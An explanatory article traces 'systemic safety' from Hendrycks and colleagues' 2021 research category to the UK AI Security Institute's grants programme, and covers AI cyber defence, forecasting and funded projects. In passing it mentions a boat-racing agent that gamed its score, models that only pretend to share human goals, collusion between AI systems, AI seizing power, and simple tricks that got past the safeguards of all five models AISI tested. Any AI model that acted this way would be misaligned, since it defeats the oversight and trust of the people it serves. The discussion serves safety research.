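# Systemic safety: from a 2021 machine learning research category to the UK's AI grants programme

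## The 2021 paper and its fourth category of safety research

"Systemic safety" refers to research on the surroundings in which people use artificial intelligence (AI), rather than on the AI model itself. Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors used the term in a 2021 paper for research that applies machine learning to hazards around AI systems, such as insecure software or poor institutional decisions, that could make those systems fail or let someone misdirect them. In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) used a similar term, "systemic AI safety", for a different purpose, to describe research on the broader risks to society from deploying AI.

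Engineers build a machine learning (ML) system by running a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs look right on example data. They do not write the system's rules, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights afterwards or fix a mistake by rewriting one line. For that reason, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) expected conventional software safety methods to fall short. Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI.

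"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is a research roadmap and reports no experiment. It is also a recruiting document. Hendrycks wrote in comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that over a third of the ML research community should work on safety. He and his coauthors wanted people to start early because designers settle most safety questions early. They cited a 1984 report on military aircraft, which put about 75% of the most critical safety decisions in the early part of development. They also doubted that companies would do the work unprompted, and pointed to Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

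Schulman and Steinhardt had been through a similar exercise before. With Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they had listed five research problems, all of them about accidents that arise from the poor design of an AI system. The 2021 paper revises and extends that list, and sorts the problems into four categories:

- Robustness research aims at models that keep working under attack and in rare or extreme conditions. A self-driving car has to recognise a tilted stop sign, and to disregard one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
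- Monitoring research gives human operators ways to spot misuse, unreliable outputs and hidden functions. An attacker might, for instance, train a face-recognition lock to open for whoever wears a certain piece of jewellery.
- Alignment research tries to give models objectives that match human values, which are hard to write down. In one boat-racing game an AI agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
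- Systemic safety research uses ML to reduce risks in how people handle ML systems. A model that patches insecure software around an AI system would be an example.

"Alignment" has since taken on a looser meaning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current research uses the term to mean only that an AI behaves as intended, because scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Under either definition, alignment is a property of the model, while the fourth category covers what lies outside the model.

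### Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

The argument for that category starts from the fact that ML systems run on computers alongside ordinary software, and some of them control machinery. An attacker who finds a flaw in the ordinary software can take over the whole system without fooling the model. So a developer could succeed at robustness, monitoring and alignment and still lose control of the system. Theft is a related worry, because Hendrycks and colleagues thought some models might be unsuitable for wide distribution, and a developer can only keep such a model private on secure computers.

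Institutions matter for a similar reason. People decide where to use an ML system, what to ask of it and how far to trust it in a crisis, so even a system that does exactly what its operators ask is unsafe if they ask for something dangerous. The paper's example is nuclear weapons during the Cold War, "a reliable and dependable technology" that nonetheless became especially unsafe because misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. The paper concludes that an ML system is more likely to fail, or to be used for the wrong purpose, in a setting that is "insecure or turbulent".

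The nuclear example illustrates well how context can make a dependable device dangerous, but it is less tidy than the paper suggests. The warheads were dependable, but the warning systems were not always. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, so the episode involved both technical failure and institutional judgement. The example also gives little support to the paper's proposed remedy of using ML to improve decisions. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct communications link and negotiated arms-control treaties, which were political agreements that owed nothing to forecasting software. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" seems to acknowledge this gap, since it describes its approach to governance decisions as speculative. Its argument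 about software is more direct, because ML that finds flaws in code acts on the hazard itself.

A footnote in the paper's appendix makes the division of labour clearer than the main text does. It treats risk as a product:

risk = how common the hazard is × how much exposure people have to it × how much harm it does

The 2021 paper uses a wet floor to illustrate three of its four categories. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor sooner, making the hazard less common. Monitoring is like warning signs, which reduce exposure to the hazard. Robustness is like being young, because young adults are hurt less by a fall than elderly people. The paper gives no wet-floor counterpart for alignment, saying only that it makes systems inherently less hazardous. Just as the fan changes neither the person walking nor the sign, systemic safety research in the 2021 sense leaves the protected AI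 system as it is.

The distinction is less sharp than the wet floor example suggests, because the 2021 paper already included the second sense of the term as a side concern. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that attackers would use ML against power grids and other infrastructure, and they wanted defences for "ML and other systems". One can fit this into their definition by arguing that a society under attack is a turbulent place to operate AI, but it is more natural to describe an attack that blacks out a city as AI harming society, which is AISI's subject.

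*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* rates systemic safety as less important than monitoring. Its appendix scores twelve problems from one to three on importance, neglect and tractability. The two systemic safety problems, cyber defence and institutional decision-making, each get two for importance, while all three monitoring problems get three. Cyber defence is the only one of the twelve with top marks for both neglect and tractability. The case for working on it in 2021 was that few ML researchers did and that progress looked easy. The paper describes the scores as a rough sketch, and such scores go out of date as soon as researchers act on them.

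### The Swiss cheese picture

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses a model from accident research to show how its four categories fit together. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through the holes in every slice. In the paper's version, the slices are areas of safety research, and work on all four protects better than work on one.

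The picture is persuasive because of some implicit arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four layers and each misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, the share of hazards that gets through all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the layers always fail together, the share is 1 in 10, and three of the four layers add nothing.

Real systems presumably fall in between, but even a little shared failure lets many more hazards through. Suppose each layer still misses 10% of hazards, but one hazard in a hundred disables all four layers at once, say because the intruder controls the computer they all run on. If the layers are independent for the other ninety-nine, about 1 hazard in 100 gets through. That is a hundred times the rate for fully independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Making any one layer more reliable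 against ordinary hazards would barely change the figure.

There are good reasons to doubt that the layers fail independently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's metaphor the holes open and close at random, with the emphasis on chance rather than deliberate action. That suits a hospital, where nobody is trying to give a patient the wrong drug, but it suits computer security badly, because an attacker looks for the places where the holes line up. The 2021 paper also describes its four problems as interdependent and notes that anomaly detection helps with several of them by catching models that game their objectives, catching cyberattacks, and triggering fail-safes. The paper presents this as a reason to work on all four problems, but it is equally a reason to expect that when anomaly detection fails, holes will open in several slices at once. The paper calls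 the picture "highly simplified" but does not discuss correlated failure.

Dung and Mai (2025) took up the question for alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or models that only pretend to share human goals. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current practice, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. The second and third also share a sixth, collusion between AI systems. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It does not measure actual failure rates. It also covers techniques within only one of the 2021 paper's four categories and leaves out monitoring, so it cannot settle how the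 four categories relate.

Dung and Mai argue that a layer which fails under different conditions from the rest can be worth more than a more reliable layer which fails alongside them. This is probably the best argument for systemic safety, and better than the one in the 2021 paper. Patches to an operating system and the competence of a regulator don't depend on how a model generalises from its training or whether it is deceptive.

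However, the definition partly undoes this advantage because it calls for ML tools. If a developer uses one model both to run a service and to check the service's code for flaws, a hidden fault in that model can affect both. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a version of this problem under monitoring, warning that many systems derive from a single upstream model and can inherit its hidden vulnerabilities. A defence that relies on a different model, or on conventional methods, shares fewer causes of failure with the system it protects.

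### From "External Safety" to "Systemic Safety"

The category was called "External Safety" when the paper came out in 2021, and Hendrycks's comments in the Alignment Newsletter use that name. The final version, from June 2022, uses "Systemic Safety" throughout. Its abstract explains the term as reducing "deployment hazards", while the wet-floor footnote uses the phrase "systemic hazards", which only repeats the name.

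"External" was arguably the clearer word, since it indicated where the hazards were. Later readers have interpreted "systemic" differently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains it as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy a system, which is close to the original meaning. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) limits it to traditional software security methods that give AI a secure environment and trustworthy code. This narrower reading leaves out institutions and the requirement that the tools themselves use ML. AISI's subject also goes by other names. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists "societal resilience research" under the control of AI systems.

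Hendrycks and colleagues present the category's two research directions as examples and suggest others, such as auditing tools for regulators and ML that helps people cooperate. They write that policy and governance work will be integral to safe deployment and that technical fixes have limitations, but they concentrate on technical research because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. The readership also shaped the paper's tone. Hendrycks later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The choice of topics therefore reflects what an ML laboratory could start on in 2021. It is not evidence that ML is the best way to secure software or stabilise a government, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim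 that ML is.

### System safety and systemic risk

"Systemic safety" is easily confused with two established terms. The first, system safety, is an engineering discipline that developed in American aerospace and defence programmes. Its engineers look for hazards in a product from design to disposal. The 2021 paper draws on this discipline, and the 75% figure comes from a report called *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*. The "system" in that report's field is the aircraft being built, together with its crew and procedures, while systemic safety concerns whatever surrounds the product. AI researchers also use the term "AI system safety", which in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers mechanisms outside a model that monitor, steer and constrain its behaviour without retraining it, such as guardrails that block dangerous answers. Most of these would count as monitoring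 in the 2021 scheme.

"Systemic risk" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it requires the model's provider to assess and reduce the risk. The legal test therefore starts with the model, whereas the 2021 category covers problems outside it. If an intruder altered the outputs of a small triage model on a hospital's unpatched network, that would be a typical systemic safety problem in the 2021 sense, but the model would be far too small to carry systemic risk under the Act. A very capable model that helped amateurs make weapons would carry such a risk even if every computer around it were secure.

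## Using AI for cyber defence and better decisions, 2021 to 2026

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed two lines of research under systemic safety, one on using ML to protect computer systems and the other on using it to help political and military leaders make good decisions in a crisis. Cyber defence has advanced a lot since 2021, largely because general-purpose language models became good at reading and writing code. AI forecasting has also improved, though better forecasts do not automatically lead to better decisions.

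### Three uses of ML against attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ML to detect intruders, find flaws in software and repair those flaws.

Intrusion detection looks for signs that an attacker is already inside a network, such as a program sending data for no apparent reason. The detector learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags departures from it. This is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and a detector catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one harmless event in a thousand. Staff would get nine real alarms among about 1,000 false ones, and would probably soon stop reading the alarms. The 2021 paper therefore proposed judging warnings by precision (the share of alarms that are real) as well as recall (the share of attacks caught), and by how much notice they give.

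Vulnerability finding takes place before anyone has broken in. The standard automated method is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can also read the code and work out which input would make the program fail. In automatic patching, the model also rewrites the faulty code, and tests then check that the flaw is gone and the program still works. In 2021 this was mostly a hope, which Hendrycks and colleagues based on early models that could write short programs.

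### When an attack pays

Defenders can rarely make an attack impossible, so they try to make it cost more than it is worth. For an attacker who wants money, an attack pays if

chance of success × gain > cost

If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing £50,000, the expected gain is £500, so an attack that costs £100 is worthwhile but one that costs £2,000 is not. If the victim patches the software and cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected gain falls to £50, and even the £100 attack loses money.

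Hendrycks and colleagues worried that ML might lower attackers' costs by giving them "a larger menu of options that require negligible effort". If AI cuts the cost of the £100 attack to £10, the attack becomes profitable again despite the patch, and the defender has to push its chance of success below 0.02%. Each tenfold fall in the attacker's costs requires a tenfold fall in the chance of success to restore the old balance. This calculation leaves out the risk of arrest, and it fits criminals better than governments, whose gain from an attack may not be financial.

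### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatically finding and patching software flaws was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design. The organisers planted 63 flaws in projects built from real open-source programs, including the network tool Wireshark. They based most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

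A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a working patch, because patches help developers most. Late submissions earned as little as half. The penalty for wrong answers was surprisingly small. A system that was right only half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its score for it. The organisers wanted teams to experiment, but a maintainer who had to read the submissions would probably have set a harsher penalty.

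Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, 37% were found and 25% patched. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws. These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a user who ran only one should expect less.

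DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a patch, a crash-triggering input or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, and several teams could score for the same flaw, so this figure is not the cost of fixing a flaw. Total spending in the final was $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. The cost of fixing a flaw with a single well-chosen system is presumably between the two figures, and either would be cheap for a serious flaw in widely used software.

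Every scored project in the competition came with harnesses, small test programs that feed inputs into the code. The organisers left five projects unscored because they had none. Outside a competition, the job is harder because somebody has to write a harness before this kind of search can start.

### Proving that a class of flaw is absent

Fuzzing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. There are about 10^24 possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program behaves properly on every input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Until recently, it took too much labour to use on ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal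 software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, worked on the project. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. DARPA's organisers had also built their challenges on OSS-Fuzz.

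The method turns each existing fuzz test into a mathematical statement that no input up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash with a memory error. Claude then writes a proof of the statement, and a conventional program called Rocq checks it. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also exposed bugs, because a false statement has no proof. Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

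This is arguably the closest match so far to what the 2021 paper called for. A proof reduces an attacker's chance of success to zero for one kind of attack, however cheap that attack becomes, whereas a patch only lowers it. The method also avoids most of the danger of relying on one model both to run a service and to check it, because Rocq would reject a false proof even if Claude had a hidden fault.

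The guarantee is narrow, however. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover flaws that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when hardware misbehaves. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use, and only to the parts of each library that the test program exercises. A library without memory errors can still have other security flaws, such as letting the wrong person log in.

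### Fixes that arrive late

By 2026, AI models could find possible software flaws faster than people could review them. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In six months of scanning important software, the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000.

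Repairs were slower still. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's main vulnerability-finding effort, despite thousands of reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to understand each report, write or check a patch and make sure it breaks nothing else. Keeping an unfixed flaw secret offers limited protection, because if one company's model can find it, another model probably can too.

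The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how little time defenders may have. PHP is a programming language behind much of the web, including sites built with WordPress. Two flaws in it let a stranger run code on a server without logging in, and were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the planned announcement and that PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October.

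Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the release. In *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, Poireault dated the leak to one day before the planned disclosure, so it cannot explain the first attempts. Either somebody had found a flaw independently or information had got out earlier. It is not clear whether the attackers used AI.

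A fix also protects nobody until someone installs it. Operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Suppose, in the earlier example, that 80% of servers have the patch and an attacker picks targets at random. The average chance of success is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%, so the expected gain is £140 and the £100 attack still pays. It stops paying only when about 89% of servers have the patch.

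Alspach reported that the security firm WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws but did not establish how many organisations the attackers had compromised. The episode and the backlog of unfixed reports suggest that better tools for checking, distributing and installing fixes would now help more than another tool for finding flaws.

### Forecasts and overlooked considerations

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed forecasting tools for leaders, which would estimate the probability of events such as a war or an epidemic over the coming months or years. An ML system could read more than any analyst and might be less partisan. They also proposed advisory systems that would raise questions nobody had asked, by recalling similar past situations, naming people a decision would affect or suggesting other options. They warned that leaders might rely too heavily on an accurate tool, or take bigger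 risks because they had one.

A good forecaster has to be calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration is not enough on its own. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell one day from another. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

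Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who says 70% every day averages 0.21, while one who says 90% on some days and 10% on others averages 0.09.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Hendrycks and Steinhardt, introduced an early test of the idea called Autocast, a collection of thousands of questions from public forecasting tournaments. The questions were paired with news articles sorted by date, so that a model could see only what a human forecaster could have read at the time. The best model got about 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, while the human crowd got more than 90%. Larger models and models that could consult the news did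 better.

The gap then narrowed quickly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot leak. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend linearly, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to whether people or models forecast better now.

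Much of the 2021 proposal would remain untested even if a model beat every superforecaster. A leader in a crisis needs to know what would happen under each option, such as whether a blockade is more likely than negotiation to start a war. Only one option gets tried, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. Advisory systems are even harder to test, because there is no definitive list of what a leader overlooked.

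Rare disasters are another difficulty for forecasting. Hendrycks lists an objection from the writer Nassim Taleb that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security about extreme events. The Brier score illustrates the problem. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who correctly says "1%" averages 0.0099, and one who says "impossible" averages 0.0100. A government would want to know which forecaster is right, but telling them apart by their scores would take a very long record.

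### The 2022 restatement and cooperation between AI systems

In 2022 Hendrycks restated the category for readers whose main concern was existential risk. He made a more dramatic case for cyber defence, arguing that the spread of stolen AI models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons, and that attacks on power grids could push great powers towards war and lead them to build dangerous AI weapons. He supported using AI to improve decisions by pointing to moments such as the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders had to act fast and with little foresight.

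Hendrycks also added a third full area, cooperative AI, which the 2021 paper had mentioned only as a future possibility. Research in this area aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with people and with each other. If one system tried to seize power, others working together might restrain it, provided their combined power was greater. He rated cooperative AI as more important than cyber defence or decision-making, but less tractable.

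Critics could object that AI systems that cooperate well might also collude against people. Hendrycks argued that researchers can favour traits that help cooperation but not collusion, such as a disposition to help strangers, which is of little use to a closed group of conspirators. This argument is reasonable within limits, but it also shows how much the category had broadened, because systemic safety was supposed to concern a model's surroundings rather than its dispositions.

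### Dual use and the capabilities objection

The main objection to all this work is that it may help attackers, because a tool that finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advised researchers to stick to techniques that are "clearly defensive". In 2022, for example, Hendrycks considered detectors of malicious programs acceptable, but not automated penetration testers, which break into systems to expose their weaknesses.

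The field's biggest successes have not been purely defensive. DARPA's competition gave points for inputs that trigger a flaw, which is the first step in many attacks, and DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems. The 2021 paper was inconsistent on this, since it recommended using ML to find vulnerabilities and there is no purely defensive way to do that. Defenders do have some advantages, because they can scan code before releasing it and no attacker can use a flaw once everyone has patched it, but the PHP case shows how long that can take. Proofs and patching tools are closer to the original advice, although an attacker can study a patch to learn what it fixes.

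A second version of the objection is that such research simply makes AI more capable. This applies most to forecasting, because predicting the world well is close to what people mean by intelligence. Hendrycks replied that safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities, with as little effect on general ability as possible. He thought cyber defence passed this test because it was mostly engineering that applied existing models. He was less sure about forecasting, which he called tentative, and said people should discourage the work if it began to contribute to general capabilities.

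Progress in cyber defence has mostly come from general-purpose models, which improved for commercial reasons and became good at finding software flaws in the process. The worry that defensive research would drive capabilities therefore now looks fairly weak. But the 2021 case for that research is weaker too, because Hendrycks and colleagues recommended cyber defence partly on the grounds that so few ML researchers worked on it, and AI companies now scan the world's software with their strongest models. The neglected work in 2026 comes after flaws are found, when maintainers have thousands of reports to check and some operators don't know whether they run PHP.

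## The UK grants programme, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the British government began to fund research on how society copes with AI, and called the subject systemic AI safety. The money came from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which until then had mainly tested models. AISI published its first results in May 2024, on five large language models. Basic tricks got past the safeguards of all five. None could finish complex, time-consuming tasks without human oversight, but several showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

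That last finding suggests why a testing body might look beyond models. If users can bypass any model's safeguards through prompting, some of the protection has to come from elsewhere. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) gave the more general reason that the risks from AI depend partly on "the systems and infrastructure" around the models.

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million in grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. Shahar Avin was to lead the programme with AISI's research director, Christopher Summerfield, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Avin came on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and had previously worked at Google.

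Applications opened on 15 October 2024, after a Labour government had replaced Donelan's Conservative one. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was to provide £4 million for about 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, with the other £4.5 million to follow in later phases. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, gives the length of each grant as 12 months.

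The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the grants mainly as a way to build public trust so that people would adopt AI faster. But research that improves safety can also reduce trust. For example, a study showing that doctors relied too heavily on chatbots would probably make patients safer, but give them a reason to trust the technology less.

### What AISI wanted researchers to study

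The AI Security Institute defines systemic AI safety as covering risks to society that go beyond the capabilities of individual models. Its launch post uses cyberattacks to illustrate the difference. Capability tests measure how much a model can help someone carry out an attack, while systemic safety research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and how to protect it, including by using frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for defence.

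The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) applied the same distinction to AI-generated misinformation. It excluded training a model to make fewer factual errors but included helping people to recognise and trust genuine material even when much AI output is unreliable.

AISI asked applicants to think about the next two to five years and suggested topics in ten sectors, from schools and courts to food and water. Other topics applied across sectors, such as how insurers might price AI risks or how AI agents might carry identifiers and log their actions. AISI was also interested in over-reliance, where many organisations act on the same wrong output or have no fallback when an AI service goes down.

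### How the two senses differ

The 2021 paper was mainly about protecting AI systems from their surroundings, while AISI's programme is mainly about protecting society from the AI it uses. Suppose several banks use the same AI model to spot fraudulent payments. Systemic safety as the 2021 paper described it would involve keeping intruders out of the banks' computers so that nobody could tamper with the model. AISI's programme would aim to keep payments going through if the model wrongly blocked thousands of customers on the same morning, whether or not an intruder caused the fault.

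In terms of the 2021 paper's formula for risk, Hendrycks and colleagues intended systemic safety to make hazards less common, whereas AISI's topics also include reducing exposure and harm. In the banking example, better testing before a bank adopts the model would make faults rarer, limiting how many banks depend on it would reduce exposure, and a manual backup would reduce the harm.

AISI also accepted a wider range of methods. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ML that would secure software or improve decisions, whereas AISI would fund guidelines, training, monitoring or new institutions. Lawyers, philosophers and researchers who study workplaces could therefore apply.

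The two senses of systemic safety overlap most on using AI for defence. AISI's suggested topics include automated detection of cyberattacks, which was also in the 2021 paper, and AI tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA and identifying new pathogens early.

AISI's launch post cites eight works, but not the 2021 paper, even though the grants programme and the paper's research category have similar names. The eight include a paper on system safety engineering and one on how societies can adapt to advanced AI. In its list of topics, AISI also cites earlier work by Avin and colleagues when asking which societal systems AI is most likely to affect. AISI's staff may well have known the 2021 paper, but the documents point to other influences.

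### From 300 applications to 20 projects

AISI received more than 300 applications. *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's award notice, describes an assessment run by two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, judged those on merit and potential impact, and AISI chose the final 20, fewer than 7% of all applications. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's FAQ for applicants, had warned that chance might play some part in the shortlisting, though the award notice mentions no lottery.

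The government had planned to award the grants in February 2025. AISI announced them between 14 February and 12 June 2025. Its notice uses the name AISI adopted on 14 February, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, which advertises a webinar on 12 June, describes the 20 projects as already under way. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported the awards as news in March 2026, more than eight months after the announcement.

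Most of the winners worked at universities, and their subjects varied widely. A team at Ulster University studied AI agents in judicial decisions, and one at Coventry University studied the use of synthetic data to develop driverless vehicles. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had a project on AI in hazardous industries. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham set out to develop processes for investigating AI incidents and learning from them, much as aviation authorities do after a near miss.

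Some of the projects don't fit neatly into AISI's distinction between models and their surroundings. One of the programme's seven themes was to improve decision theory so that AI systems make safer and "more aligned" choices, which would count as alignment under the 2021 paper's categories. Adel Bibi and colleagues at Oxford proposed to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer for their users. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* explains that such agents can send emails or make bank transactions. A certificate might help a bank decide which agents to let in, but the project would still test the agent rather than its surroundings. Published results from this project are hard to find.

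### Finding where a photograph was taken

A project led from the University of Southampton concerned the privacy of people who post photographs online. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models that can interpret images. They removed the location data from each photograph and asked the model to guess where it was taken.

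The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of a set of photographs resembling social media posts within one kilometre of the right spot. It did far worse on street-level images from around the world, placing only 11.6% within 100 kilometres. About 85% of the social media set contained text of the kind found on shop signs, which probably explains part of the gap. The models were therefore better at locating the sort of picture a stalker might use than the ordinary scenes that matter for disaster response.

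Some models offered a little protection by refusing to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a location 61% of the time, mostly because it refused, while GPT-4.1 almost always answered. But refusals can't solve the problem alone, because anyone can download Qwen-2.5-72B, which placed 36% of the social media set within a kilometre, and run it on their own computers without a company's permission.

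This supports AISI's case for looking beyond the model, because a photo-sharing site could warn users about revealing backgrounds whichever model a stalker uses. However, Grainge and colleagues did not test that or any other remedy. Their experiment is closer to the capability tests that AISI already ran. It also used models that companies have since replaced, and the newer models are probably more accurate.

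### False information after an attack

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how AI spreads false information after terrorist attacks and other security incidents. Stockwell (2025) confirms in *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025* that the project was part of the grants programme. The researchers interviewed 25 experts, reviewed existing studies and simulated a security incident. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role. These threats included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, and data poisoning, which plants false material in the sources that AI models learn from.

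One of these crises followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. A website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect, and riots broke out across the country. According to Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, the Turing researchers found that the site was run to make money and that AI had generated some of the false news about the murders. If advertising pays for such sites, cutting off that income could work against them whichever model writes the articles. The researchers recommended that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine these financial incentives.

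The researchers also wanted chatbots to display prominent warnings when users ask about an unfolding event. Sam Stockwell, who worked on the project, explained in the magazine Intersec (2026) that hostile groups can exploit "information voids" during a crisis, and that more people now use chatbots for news. The researchers proposed severity thresholds so that government officials would know when a false story is serious enough to need a response.

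These recommendations seem sensible, but the count of 15 crises does not show how much difference AI made. Anyone can invent a false name without software, and people would have been angry about the murders anyway. To estimate AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare how far AI-generated and human-written falsehoods spread in the same crisis, and find out whether either kind changed what people did. That would be difficult because social media companies own much of the data.

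### Cooperation among hundreds of agents

Yali Du's project at King's College London studied whether AI agents cooperate when many of them share a resource. Du co-wrote a closely related paper, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits an EPSRC grant but does not name AISI, so it is probably, but not certainly, a result of the programme.

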